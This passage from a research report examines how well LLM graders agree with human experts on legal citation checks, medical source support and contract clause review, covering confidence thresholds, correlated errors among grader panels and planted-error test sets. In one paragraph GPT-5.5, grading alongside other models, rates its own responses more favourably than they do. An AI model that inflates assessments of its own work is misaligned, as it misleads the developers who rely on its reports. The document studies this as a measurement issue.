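This procedure guarantees, with a chosen probability (90% in their tests), that agreement with humans above the threshold meets the target. If a firm allows 5% disagreement and wants 95% confidence, 98 matches out of 100 are not enough, because the upper limit on disagreement in step 3 is 6.2%. With 196 out of 200, the limit falls to 4.5% and the threshold passes. When Jung and colleagues left out this allowance for chance, GPT-4's accepted verdicts met the target in only about half of the runs.

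| Task | Target agreement | Runs that met the target | Cases left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 91% | 44% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 91% | 37% |

These figures come from a chain of three models in which a cheap grader passed its uncertain cases to a stronger one. Nobody sent the remaining undecided cases to people, so the study does not show how well human review would resolve them. Such review may be difficult, because selective checking tends to refer the cases on which experts are least likely to agree. On chatbot answers, an average of 90% of human annotators sided with the majority on the cases the graders decided, but only 82% did on the undecided ones.

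Jung and colleagues assume that the labelled items resemble the new cases and that errors become rarer as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that the second assumption can fail. They repeated the procedure on four datasets with two chains of mostly newer models and an 85% target. The procedure should have met the target in 90% of runs, but the actual figure ranged from 37% to 91%. Training a small network to estimate confidence raised the range to between 43% and 95%, but required about 3,000 more training examples per dataset. A firm that relies on such a guarantee should check it on labels it did not use to choose the threshold.

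SCOPE, the method from Badshah and colleagues, offers a weaker guarantee that lets the grader decide more cases. It keeps the error rate below the limit on average over many possible sets of labels, but any one set may give a threshold that is too low. With a 10% limit, SCOPE allows nine errors in 100 accepted verdicts on the labelled items, while Jung and colleagues' procedure allows five. Error rates in SCOPE's tests averaged 9.7% to 9.9%, so close to the limit that many individual runs probably exceeded it. A firm that will choose its threshold only once has good reason to prefer Jung and colleagues' stricter method.

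Sometimes a grader is uncertain because it lacks information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small models check answers to factual questions, and ran a web search whenever the grader was unsure. If the grader was still unsure after reading the results, it gave no verdict. On one set of questions, with a 20% limit on errors, searching let one grader decide 82% of cases instead of 7%. But with a 5% limit, no grader could decide more than 21% of cases on any of the four sets, and several could decide none. The labels also came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. Legal checks usually start with the source text available, so searching may help less there.

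All of these methods limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, which is a poor safeguard when faults are rare. If the program that passes everything unread always reported 100% confidence, it would meet a 95% target on the batch without referring any cases, given enough labels. A firm can avoid this by referring every flagged case and setting a much stricter limit on faulty passes. Meeting a 1% limit, for example, would take about 299 labelled passes with no faults.

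### Agreement among graders

Since expert labels are expensive, many developers use several graders and treat their agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. This reasoning depends on the graders making independent errors. At a 2% base rate, one flag from the working grader multiplies the odds of a fault by 9, raising its probability to 16%. Three flags from such graders would multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 and raise the probability to 94% if their errors were independent. If all three made the same errors, the probability would stay at 16% because the second and third flags would add no information.

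Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is a simpler relative of asking whether a page supports a proposition. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. Kohli converts the average correlation between the graders' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

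effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 graders and an error correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single grader on 71.8%. If the graders' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

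Some of those shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine graders were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Using one model per company did not help (1.93 votes), and the most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Similar training is a plausible cause. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

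*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement that looks much more impressive, but it did not compare the LLM graders' scores with those of any human expert. Four graders used the official rubrics to score 23 models' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian exams for prospective judges. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all graders rank the models in the same order and 0 when their rankings have nothing in common, was 0.984. The paper concludes that this validates the use of LLM graders for the benchmark, though it acknowledges in its limitations that agreement is not the same as correctness and names human validation as a next step.

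The W of 0.984 also describes agreement on the ranking of models, not on verdicts about single answers. Each model's score is an average over 74 questions, so many errors on individual answers cancel out. The averages also ranged from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, which makes most of the models easy to rank. The graders agreed less on the scores themselves. The top model received 6.45 from GPT-5.1 and 7.43 from Gemini 3 Pro. With a pass mark of 7, two graders would pass it and two would fail it.

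Agreement between graders can also look high because one verdict dominates, as can agreement between human experts. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six graders on the safety of regulated advice, pairs of graders agreed on 74% to 79% of responses, depending on the language, but alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01. A majority vote would usually have overruled Claude Haiku's objections to such advice, and without expert labels we can't tell whether that would have been an improvement.

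### Four graders and two clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) compared a panel of four graders with experts. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and tested whether AI models noticed that information was missing. The panel judged the models' responses. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of them without seeing the panel's verdicts.

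The stricter clinician passed 52% of the responses, while the graders passed 66% to 84%, a gap of 14 to 32 percentage points. The other clinician passed 70%, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient. The study is good evidence that graders can be too lenient by one competent expert's standard, but weaker evidence that they are too lenient by clinicians' standards in general.

Adding graders did not reliably bring the verdicts closer to either clinician:

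| Rule for passing a response | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with other clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 passes it | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 passes it | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of four graders pass it | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of four pass it | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four pass it | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Requiring all four graders to pass a response agreed well with the stricter clinician, probably because it makes the panel stricter, but it had no such advantage with the other clinician. Afrasyab calls this comparison exploratory, and with 50 items the confidence intervals are wide (0.27 to 0.79 around the estimate of 0.56). Many of the test items were also flawed, because 14 of the 33 different prompts behind them could still be answered after the deletion. But on the clinical items that did lack information, the gap between the graders and the human majority was larger, at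 29 points instead of 21.

All four graders passed 31 of the responses. The stricter clinician agreed with 74% of those passes and the other with 84%. A developer who treated unanimous passes as reference labels would have accepted at least five responses that a clinician had rejected.

### When a panel helps

A split panel is still a useful warning. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 91% of the items where all nine graders agreed, but on only 63% of the items where they split. Referring split cases to an expert is sensible, provided nobody treats the unanimous ones as settled. Five of the nine graders provided 90% of the panel's effective votes, so most of the benefit comes from the first few graders.

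Panels also protect against a grader that favours its own answers. When GPT-5.5 was the only grader in Afrasyab's study, it ranked itself second of the four models and rated 14% of its own responses overconfident. The other three graders put that figure at 30%. The full panel's ranking stayed the same whichever single grader Afrasyab removed.

A panel is most valuable when its members fail for different reasons. A database lookup that detects invented cases and a language model that reads real ones are likely to complement each other better than two language models with the same prompt. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine graders' errors would make the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Developers need reference labels to measure that correlation because they can't establish the graders' independence from the panel's verdicts alone.

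*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, shows how a small panel of graders can direct expert time. Two graders, DeepSeek and Claude, judged 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the study's authors then labelled those 252, plus 252 on which the graders had agreed, without seeing either verdict. DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the human and Claude more lenient. When the two groups were weighted by their share of all responses, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% and Claude on 90.0%. These figures imply that both graders gave the same wrong verdict on about 5% of all responses. Labelling only the disagreements would have missed these shared errors, which make up more than half of DeepSeek's total.

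## Agreement on citation checks

A citation can be wrong in at least five ways, and a database lookup detects only some of them. The table shows how a brief could go wrong when citing *Mullane*, 339 U.S. 306, 314, for the rule that due process requires "notice reasonably calculated" to inform the people affected.

| Step | Example of a fault | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | No case has that volume and page number | Database lookup |
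| The name matches | The brief puts another case's name before 339 U.S. 306 | Database lookup |
| The quotation is exact | "Notice reasonably designed" | Text of the opinion |
| The page is right | 309 instead of 314 | Text with official page numbers, and sometimes judgement |
| The source supports the claim | The brief says everyone must receive notice in person | Reading and judgement |

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson separate the first two steps of a citation check, which need only a database, from the other three, which need the text of the opinion. A program that has the text can compare a quotation word for word, but whether a page supports a claim is often debatable, as with page 318 of *Mullane*.

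A citation can pass all five steps and still be useless if a later court has overruled the case. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, similarly treats whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose as separate from whether it exists and supports the claim.

Researchers test citation graders either against people's verdicts or against errors they have planted, and a grader can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Agreement with people shows whether the grader judges citations as they do, including when they are mistaken. Tests with planted errors show whether it finds those kinds of error, but researchers usually assume that every citation they left unaltered is sound.

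### The limits of a lookup

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs and could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Most of the missing citations used numbering from Westlaw or Lexis, two subscription databases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are invented and a tenth of the real ones are missing from the database. A program that flags every missing citation would catch all 20 but also raise 98 false alarms, as many as the working grader raises in the running example.

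Of 132 real citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as faulty and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources, such as later opinions that cited the same case.

Human reviewers do not agree perfectly on this step either. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, a repost of an audit of biomedical papers, reports that an automated check for invented references had 91% precision, meaning that 91% of its flags were right. Three reviewers judged 500 entries without seeing the check's results, and their agreement was 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The audit's design could not show how many invented references the check missed.

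### Planted errors in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues built a dataset called LePhantomCite to test graders on all five steps. It has 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. A thousand of the excerpts come from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements of what a case decided, which older language models generated and the researchers checked by hand.

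The planting method differed by error type:

- **Non-existent case:** a made-up series of court reports with random volume and page numbers.
- **Wrong name:** the name or the reference of another real case.
- **Wrong page:** an earlier page of the same opinion.
- **Misquotation:** synonyms for one or two words.
- **Misstated claim:** a changed description of what the court decided, in addition to the real mistakes among the 300 AI-written statements.

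The graders worked as agents, which means that they could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions before giving a verdict. On the 390 excerpts set aside for testing, GPT-5 had a recall (sensitivity) of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines recall R with precision P, the predictive value of a flag:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408

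This matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report directly. About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms, even though roughly a quarter of the citations in the dataset are faulty.

| | Faults in test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: non-existent case | 31 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Recall: wrong name | 57 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Recall: misquotation | 42 | 95% | 79% | 72% |
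| Recall: wrong page | 53 | 53% | 19% | 4% |
| Recall: misstated claim | 131 | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Recall: all faults | 314 | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Precision | | 40.8% | 16.9% | 76.1% |
| F1 | | 55.0% | 27.0% | 68.8% |

The fault counts follow from the published percentages. The paper reports 4% for Claude Code on wrong pages, with a margin of 14 points either way. That margin can't be right for a figure so close to zero, but Claude Code's overall recall is consistent with a figure of about 4%.

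Wrong pages were the hardest errors for all three systems, partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The paper's 53% for GPT-5 replaces the 18.2% in the earlier blog post by Liu and colleagues. A firm with a subscription database could probably do better, since its grader would have the page numbers.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 missed 49 faults, often for mundane reasons. In 18 cases the agent reached its 30-step limit before checking the citation. In another 15 it stopped early, overlooked part of the excerpt or returned its answer in the wrong format. Two-thirds of the misses are therefore weak evidence about whether the model can judge legal support. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, so newer models may well do better.

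False alarms are a bigger problem for a firm with few faulty citations. If the test excerpts are typical of the dataset, they contain about 1,040 sound citations, on which GPT-5 raised roughly 385 false alarms and Claude Code about 60. If 2% of a firm's citations were faulty, only about 4% of GPT-5's flags would be correct, compared with about 18% of Claude Code's. These are rough estimates because one citation can be flagged more than once.

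Recall is much lower from memory alone, with GPT-5 catching 58.2% of the faults when it had no tools. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without a database, and all but one scored between 41 and 59 out of 100 at spotting and correcting wrong citation numbers. On another task, which asked whether a cited case was the right authority, the small Mistral-7B unexpectedly outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96 to 70. A model that habitually gives one answer could do well on such a task. The scores also came from a GPT-4o-mini grader that legal experts have yet to validate on a large scale.

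### What planted errors leave out

Some of LePhantomCite's errors are easier to detect than real ones. A chatbot that invents a case usually gives it a plausible reference, whereas the planted references belong to series of court reports that do not exist. GPT-5 caught all 31 of these faults, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 9%. The misstated claims are more realistic because most are mistakes that language models actually made. A second expert checked 40 of these labels and agreed with 95%.

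The untouched citations are a less obvious weakness. Liu and colleagues originally assumed that they were all sound, but GPT-5 found 17 slips by the lawyers who wrote the briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". The researchers first counted these flags as false alarms, then corrected the labels. The correction covered only GPT-5's false alarms and only three of the five error types. If the lawyers also cited some wrong pages or misstated some cases, a grader that flagged those errors would still lose precision.

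Planted errors are still the best way to find out which steps a grader can do. Real filings are a useful second test if somebody counts the errors. Georgia Tech researchers tried a new open-source checker on 26 court filings known to contain false citations, but *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (Georgia Tech, 2026) doesn't give the checker's miss rate or false-alarm rate.

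### Similar scores and different errors

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, combined planted errors with human review. The researchers generated a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, with web pages as sources, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. Eight graders each judged 624 pairs of claim and source on whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the facts. The graders' agreement with the reference labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 on relevance and from 0.58 to 0.70 on factual support.

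Leung and colleagues treat a pass as the positive verdict, so their "false positive" is a bad citation that the grader accepted (here, a missed fault) and their "false negative" is a good citation that it rejected (here, a false alarm). The table converts their factual-support results for two graders to this report's terms. The sensitivities and the second F1 follow from the published figures.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
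|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| F1 with a pass as positive | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| F1 with a fault as positive | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 86% |
| Specificity | 53% | 82% |

GPT-OSS-120B is far stricter than GPT-5.4-mini, although the two have similar kappas. In the batch of 1,000 citations with 20 faults, GPT-OSS-120B would catch nearly all 20 and raise about 461 false alarms, while GPT-5.4-mini would catch about 17 and raise about 179. F1 doesn't help choose between them, because which one scores higher depends on which verdict counts as positive.

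The eight graders rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of planted error. Their main failing was that they also rejected many claims that the reference labels counted as supported. A test with only planted errors would have missed this failing and made all eight look excellent.

The study also shows the risk of assuming that unaltered items are sound. The researchers left about 40% of the claims unaltered, or roughly 250 of the 624 pairs, but only 115 pairs passed on factual support. More than half of the unaltered claims therefore lacked support, according to the study's own labels. A developer who had labelled them all as sound would have marked graders wrong for correctly flagging the unsupported ones.

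The low kappas on relevance may partly reflect the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 0.32. Judging from the figures, it rejected about 46% of the sources labelled relevant and accepted almost none of the irrelevant ones. But the rubric's test for relevance is whether the page provides "supporting information for the claims", so a strict reader could reasonably reject an on-topic page that contradicts the claim. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between the two questions and name it as the most common cause of disagreement on relevance. A legal rubric that mixed "same topic" with "supports the proposition" would cause the same problem with page 309 of *Mullane*.

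### Labels that start from a model's verdict

Six language models and one human reviewer produced the reference labels in Leung and colleagues' study. The models judged every pair independently. All six agreed on 870 decisions, which the reviewer confirmed, and they split on 378, which the reviewer settled. No second person labelled the items, so the study could not measure how often two people would have agreed.

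A reviewer who sees a unanimous verdict first may accept it too readily. Shared mistakes like those of Kohli's nine graders would be hard to notice among the 870, and any that the reviewer missed would raise the measured agreement of graders that made the same mistakes.

Two of the eight graders, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had also helped to draft the labels. GPT-5-mini ranked first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on factual support, though the latter's lead was within the margin of error. Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap between graders and label drafters does not drive their findings, citing the decisions that the human settled. On those decisions, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, with an F1 of 0.83. But on factual support, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.75 to 0.67, and GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the labels, led with 0.78. This is a reason to doubt the ranking on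 factual support, although these were also the hardest cases and some change in order would be normal.

An earlier study from the same firm had even less human checking. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that only 39% to 77% of the citations from leading models were factually accurate. The researchers calibrated their grader by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements, and they report no error rates for it. If the grader rejected sound citations as often as GPT-5.4-mini did in the later study, a report whose citations were all sound would score only 82%. The models' citations may therefore have been better than the published scores suggest.

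### When people see the verdict first

The best evidence on how a model's verdict affects human labels comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search system evaluations. For *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) collected 45 systems' answers to real search queries. Trained human assessors and GPT-4o judged whether the first source cited for each sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all. The assessors labelled 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and on 14 others they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own.

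| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| "No support" from assessors | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" from GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

The kappas and percentages of "no support" can be calculated from the published counts. When the assessors saw the model's label, agreement was 16 points higher, and the gap between how often people and GPT-4o chose "no support" shrank from about 17 points to 12.

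The obvious explanation for the extra agreement is that the assessors deferred to GPT-4o. The label may also have drawn their attention to support they would otherwise have missed, in which case some of the extra agreement would reflect better human labels. The topics also differed between the conditions, so their difficulty may have differed too. A large difference is less likely, because GPT-4o's own labels had a similar distribution in both. A cleaner experiment would give all the assessors the same items, show the model's label to a random half of them, and make some of those labels deliberately wrong.

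Whatever the explanation, the 72% isn't evidence that people independently agree with GPT-4o. A developer may still use a model to draft labels to save time, but the agreement figure should then come from a separate sample that experts label without seeing any verdict.

The 56% may also understate GPT-4o's accuracy, since the assessors made mistakes too. Another person re-judged 537 of the disagreements, and their judgements had a kappa of 0.27 with GPT-4o's but only 0.07 with the original assessors'. Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors, and this result does suggest that the assessors were wrong in many of the disagreements. However, a kappa of 0.27 is still low and rests on one person's judgement, and a study of disagreements cannot reveal errors that GPT-4o and the assessors shared.

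GPT-4o and the assessors agreed more closely when ranking whole systems, putting the 45 systems in a similar order (Kendall's tau above 0.79). That result is useful for choosing a drafting tool, but for a lawyer checking one citation, the relevant figure is the 56% agreement on individual citations.

### Physicians and medical references

The grader SourceCheckup checks whether the medical sources that chatbots cite support the statements they are cited for. According to the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), its verdicts agreed with the consensus of three US-licensed physicians 88% of the time. Stanford HAI says the doctors agreed with each other less often. Everything PR News, a trade site, puts the grader's agreement with the consensus at 88.7% and the agreement between doctors at 86.1%, on 400 pairs of statement and source.

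Comparing the grader with a consensus favours the grader, as with Chi and colleagues' clinicians. In a simple model where doctors err independently and equally often, 86.1% agreement between two doctors would mean that each was right about 92.5% of the time. The majority of three would be right about 98% of the time, and a fourth doctor would agree with that majority on about 91% of pairs. SourceCheckup's 88.7% agreement with the consensus is slightly lower, though with 400 pairs the difference could be due to chance. The evidence supports the claim that the grader is about as good as another doctor, but not that it is better.

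The agreement rate also limits how wrong the grader's overall results can be. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. If the grader disagreed with the doctors on 11% of these statements, the doctors' figure would be between 19%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, and 41%, if every one was a missed fault. Even 19% would be alarming for medical advice. But an 11% disagreement rate would be far too high to give a useful limit for a legal batch with 2% faults.

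### Easy faults and hard faults

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) used human labels to study the choice of grader and the choice of faults. They first tested five automated graders on 208 human-labelled pairs, each containing a scientific claim and a passage. Their positive class is also "supported", so the table shows their results after conversion.

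| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 90% | 0.46 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 46% | 0.31 |
| RAGAS | 96% | 30% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 25% | 0.16 |

Much of this variation comes from how strict each grader is. Three of them return a continuous score, and all three separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well when the default cut-offs were ignored. AttrScore-3B, a small model that runs on one machine, did as well as GPT-4o on this measure. A firm that dislikes a grader's balance of errors may therefore only need to change the cut-off.

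The graders' strictness had a large effect on results in practice. Goo and colleagues ran the five graders on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Two studies using different graders could report those figures for equally good systems.

On 300 of these citations, AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI agreed with one another 83% to 92% of the time, almost entirely on citations that no grader flagged. When the researchers measured agreement on each verdict separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended, it was 0.90 to 0.96 for passes but only 0.27 to 0.30 for flags. Between 60% and 80% of the citations that one grader flagged would have passed under another.

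Goo and colleagues attribute much of the spread in flag rates to false alarms by the strict graders. That is plausible, but the error rates from the first test cannot apply to these answers. DeBERTa-NLI wrongly flagged 75% of the supported claims in the labelled set but flagged only about 18% of the 300 citations. AttrScore-3B wrongly flagged 10% of the supported claims and flagged about 4% of the citations. With those error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give a negative fault rate for both graders. The claims in the AI-written answers were probably easier to match to their sources than those in the labelled set.

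To control missed faults, the researchers set a threshold using citations already known to be unsupported. They put the grader's support scores for n such citations in order and choose the score at position k, where:

k = (n + 1) × target catch rate, rounded up

With 199 unsupported citations and a target of 90%, k is 180. The grader flags every new citation that scores at or below the 180th-lowest of the 199 scores. On average, this catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations, provided they resemble the 199.

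Goo and colleagues set the threshold using passages that came from the right research paper but did not answer the question. It caught 90% of new faults of the same kind, but only 37% of claims that people had labelled as unsupported by a passage on the same subject. Catching 90% of these harder faults would have meant flagging about 46% of all citations in use.

A developer who plants wrong page numbers in a legal validation set also has to choose between easy and hard errors. Changing the *Mullane* citation to a page about the bank's trust fund creates an easy error. Changing it to page 309, which discusses the newspaper notice, creates a harder one that a lawyer in a hurry is also more likely to miss.

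## Agreement on clause review, and why tasks differ

A citation check tests whether a page supports a claim, while clause review involves at least four questions: whether a clause is present, what it says, whether it departs from a required position, and how risky it is. Lawyers have more room to disagree from each question to the next, so an agreement rate for "contract review" depends heavily on which of these questions the validation set contains.

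### Four questions about one clause

*ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of contract clauses with lawyers' ratings, includes a clause from an agreement between Todos and its reseller. The clause limits each party's total liability to "the amounts paid or payable by the Reseller to Todos" in the twelve months before a claim. The limit does not apply to breaches of confidentiality, infringement of intellectual property, or a party's indemnification obligations (its promises to cover the other side's losses from certain claims).

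Any lawyer would agree that this contract has a liability cap, but caps are occasionally harder to find. In another *ACORD* clause, headed "Sponsor's Maximum Obligation", a racing business promises that its sponsor will never owe more than the sponsorship fee. A grader looking for the words "limitation of liability" would miss it, but two lawyers would be unlikely to disagree that it caps liability. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of 19 models on 41 categories of legal risk, describes this kind of search as a common first step in contract review that lawyers give to junior assistants.

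Deciding what the clause says takes more interpretation. The twelve months run back from "the interposition of the claim", which could mean the date of a letter of complaint or the date of a lawsuit. Suppose the reseller pays $10,000 a month from the start of the contract, sends a letter of complaint after three months and sues after nine. The cap is $30,000 if the letter counts as the claim and $90,000 if the lawsuit does. Most lawyers would still summarise the clause the same way unless asked about dates.

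Whether the clause departs from a required position depends on how the client worded that position. Under Ironclad's sample rule, liability must have a cap tied to the fees paid, and may be unlimited only for standard exceptions such as fraud. The Todos clause has the cap but no exception for fraud, and it leaves three other kinds of liability unlimited. One lawyer could pass the clause because those three exceptions are common, while another could flag it because the rule does not name them, and a third could flag it because it has no exception for fraud.

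The risk a clause poses depends on facts outside it. Unlimited indemnification is dangerous for the party that promises it and valuable to the other side. Risk also depends on the size of the deal, the insurance, the chance of a claim, and whether local law would enforce a cap on liability. Two lawyers could therefore agree on the meaning of every word in a clause, yet one could rate its risk 2 out of 5 and the other 4.

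### Checking the answers on which everyone agrees

Harvey, a legal AI company, has built a benchmark on what contracts say. *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) describes more than 4,000 data points of three kinds. Some are facts stated word for word, such as a partnership's name. Others are answers based on one term, such as whether the partnership has an investment objective, and the rest are answers based on several terms read together.

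Harvey gave the same contracts and questions to transactional lawyers and to its own software. Harvey's legal researchers settled the disagreements and reviewed a sample of the answers on which the two agreed. In later tests, they again review samples of both matching and differing answers to keep correcting the reference labels.

Reviewing agreed answers matters because two matching answers can both be wrong. Suppose a lawyer and the software agree on 900 of 1,000 questions, and 45 of those 900 answers are wrong. If the researchers settle only the 100 disagreements, the 45 errors become reference labels. The lawyer and the software both appear 4.5 percentage points more accurate than they are, and a better system that answers those 45 questions correctly loses marks. The sample of agreed answers they review has to be fairly large. If they check 100 of the 900 and find no errors, up to about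 25 of the 900 could still be wrong. De la Roche does not report how many agreed answers Harvey checked or how many were wrong.

The software and the lawyers tended to make different mistakes, which should keep shared errors fairly rare. Lawyers made one-off slips, such as swapping buyer and seller. When a contract mentioned another document without giving its contents, the software sometimes guessed at them, while lawyers noted that the information was missing. The software also gave answers that were too literal. When a lease required consent to an assignment, a model might answer that it required consent and notice, because asking for consent involves giving notice. De la Roche calls such answers "technically correct", so marking them wrong enforces a convention among lawyers about how to answer, which a grader could learn from the rubric but not from the contract.

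### LeMAJ: splitting answers into units

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, compared a grader with lawyers on answers to questions about contracts. The researchers, from the contract-software company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, first asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers typically split an answer into separate assertions, checked each against the contract, and looked for anything missing. LeMAJ follows the same steps:

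1. A language model receives the contract, the question and the answer, and splits the answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information.
2. It tags each point as incorrect, as accurate but irrelevant to the question, or as correct and relevant.
3. It adds a "missing" point for each important omission.
4. The numbers of points with each tag give two scores:

correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

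relevance = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + irrelevant + missing)

In one example, the question is about payment terms. The answer says that payment depends on a schedule, and that invoices are due within 45 days unless an order form says otherwise. LeMAJ counts the first two points as correct and the order form exception as irrelevant, and adds a missing point about suspending services for late payment. Correctness is 2 / 2 = 1, and relevance is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67. A lawyer could reasonably object that an exception to the 45-day limit is highly relevant to the question.

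Enguehard and colleagues tested LeMAJ on about 1,000 questions and answers from Robin AI's own data and on 170 from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. Because the LegalBench answers contained too few errors, the researchers wrote 20 of the 170 to be wholly or partly wrong. Lawyers scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The grader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

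| | Robin AI's data | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: correlation with lawyers | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Correctness: same score as lawyers | 95% | 88% |
| Relevance: correlation with lawyers | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Relevance: same score as lawyers | 50% | 35% |

None of the other automated methods in the study had a correlation above 0.25, so splitting answers into points seems to help. The shares of identical scores are less impressive. A program that gave every LegalBench answer full marks could match the lawyers on correctness for up to 150 of the 170 answers, which is also 88%. On relevance it would match them on 48%, more than LeMAJ did. This is partly because the researchers rounded LeMAJ's scores down to the nearest 0.25, so a score of 0.99 counted as 0.75.

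The large gap between the two correlations for correctness probably comes from the planted errors. In one set of Robin AI's answers that lawyers had tagged, only 24 of 1,287 points were incorrect. When the lawyers' scores vary so little, a few mistakes by the grader can greatly lower the correlation. The 20 faulty answers gave the LegalBench set much more variation. The 0.70 correlation is therefore better evidence that LeMAJ can detect errors, but only errors like those the researchers wrote.

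Choosing a grader by overall agreement alone can favor one that misses every factual error, as one of the paper's side experiments shows. Enguehard and colleagues trained Haiku, a smaller Claude model, on lawyers' tags. It matched the lawyers on 82% of points, compared with 76% for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet tagged 41 points as incorrect, but Haiku tagged none, so it missed all 24 of the errors that the lawyers had found.

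### Where splitting helped the lawyers

Enguehard and colleagues also tested whether the split makes lawyers agree more with one another. Two lawyers reviewed 150 LegalBench answers using the five-step scale, and lawyers also reviewed the same answers by tagging the points LeMAJ had separated.

| Answers on which the two reviewers agreed | Five-step scale | Tagging points |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 115 of 150 (77%) | 132 of 150 (88%) |
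| Relevance | 80 of 150 (53%) | 81 of 150 (54%) |

Agreement on correctness rose by 11 percentage points overall. The paper's results for each of 12 contract types show that it rose in eight types and fell in one, while agreement on relevance rose in six and fell in five.

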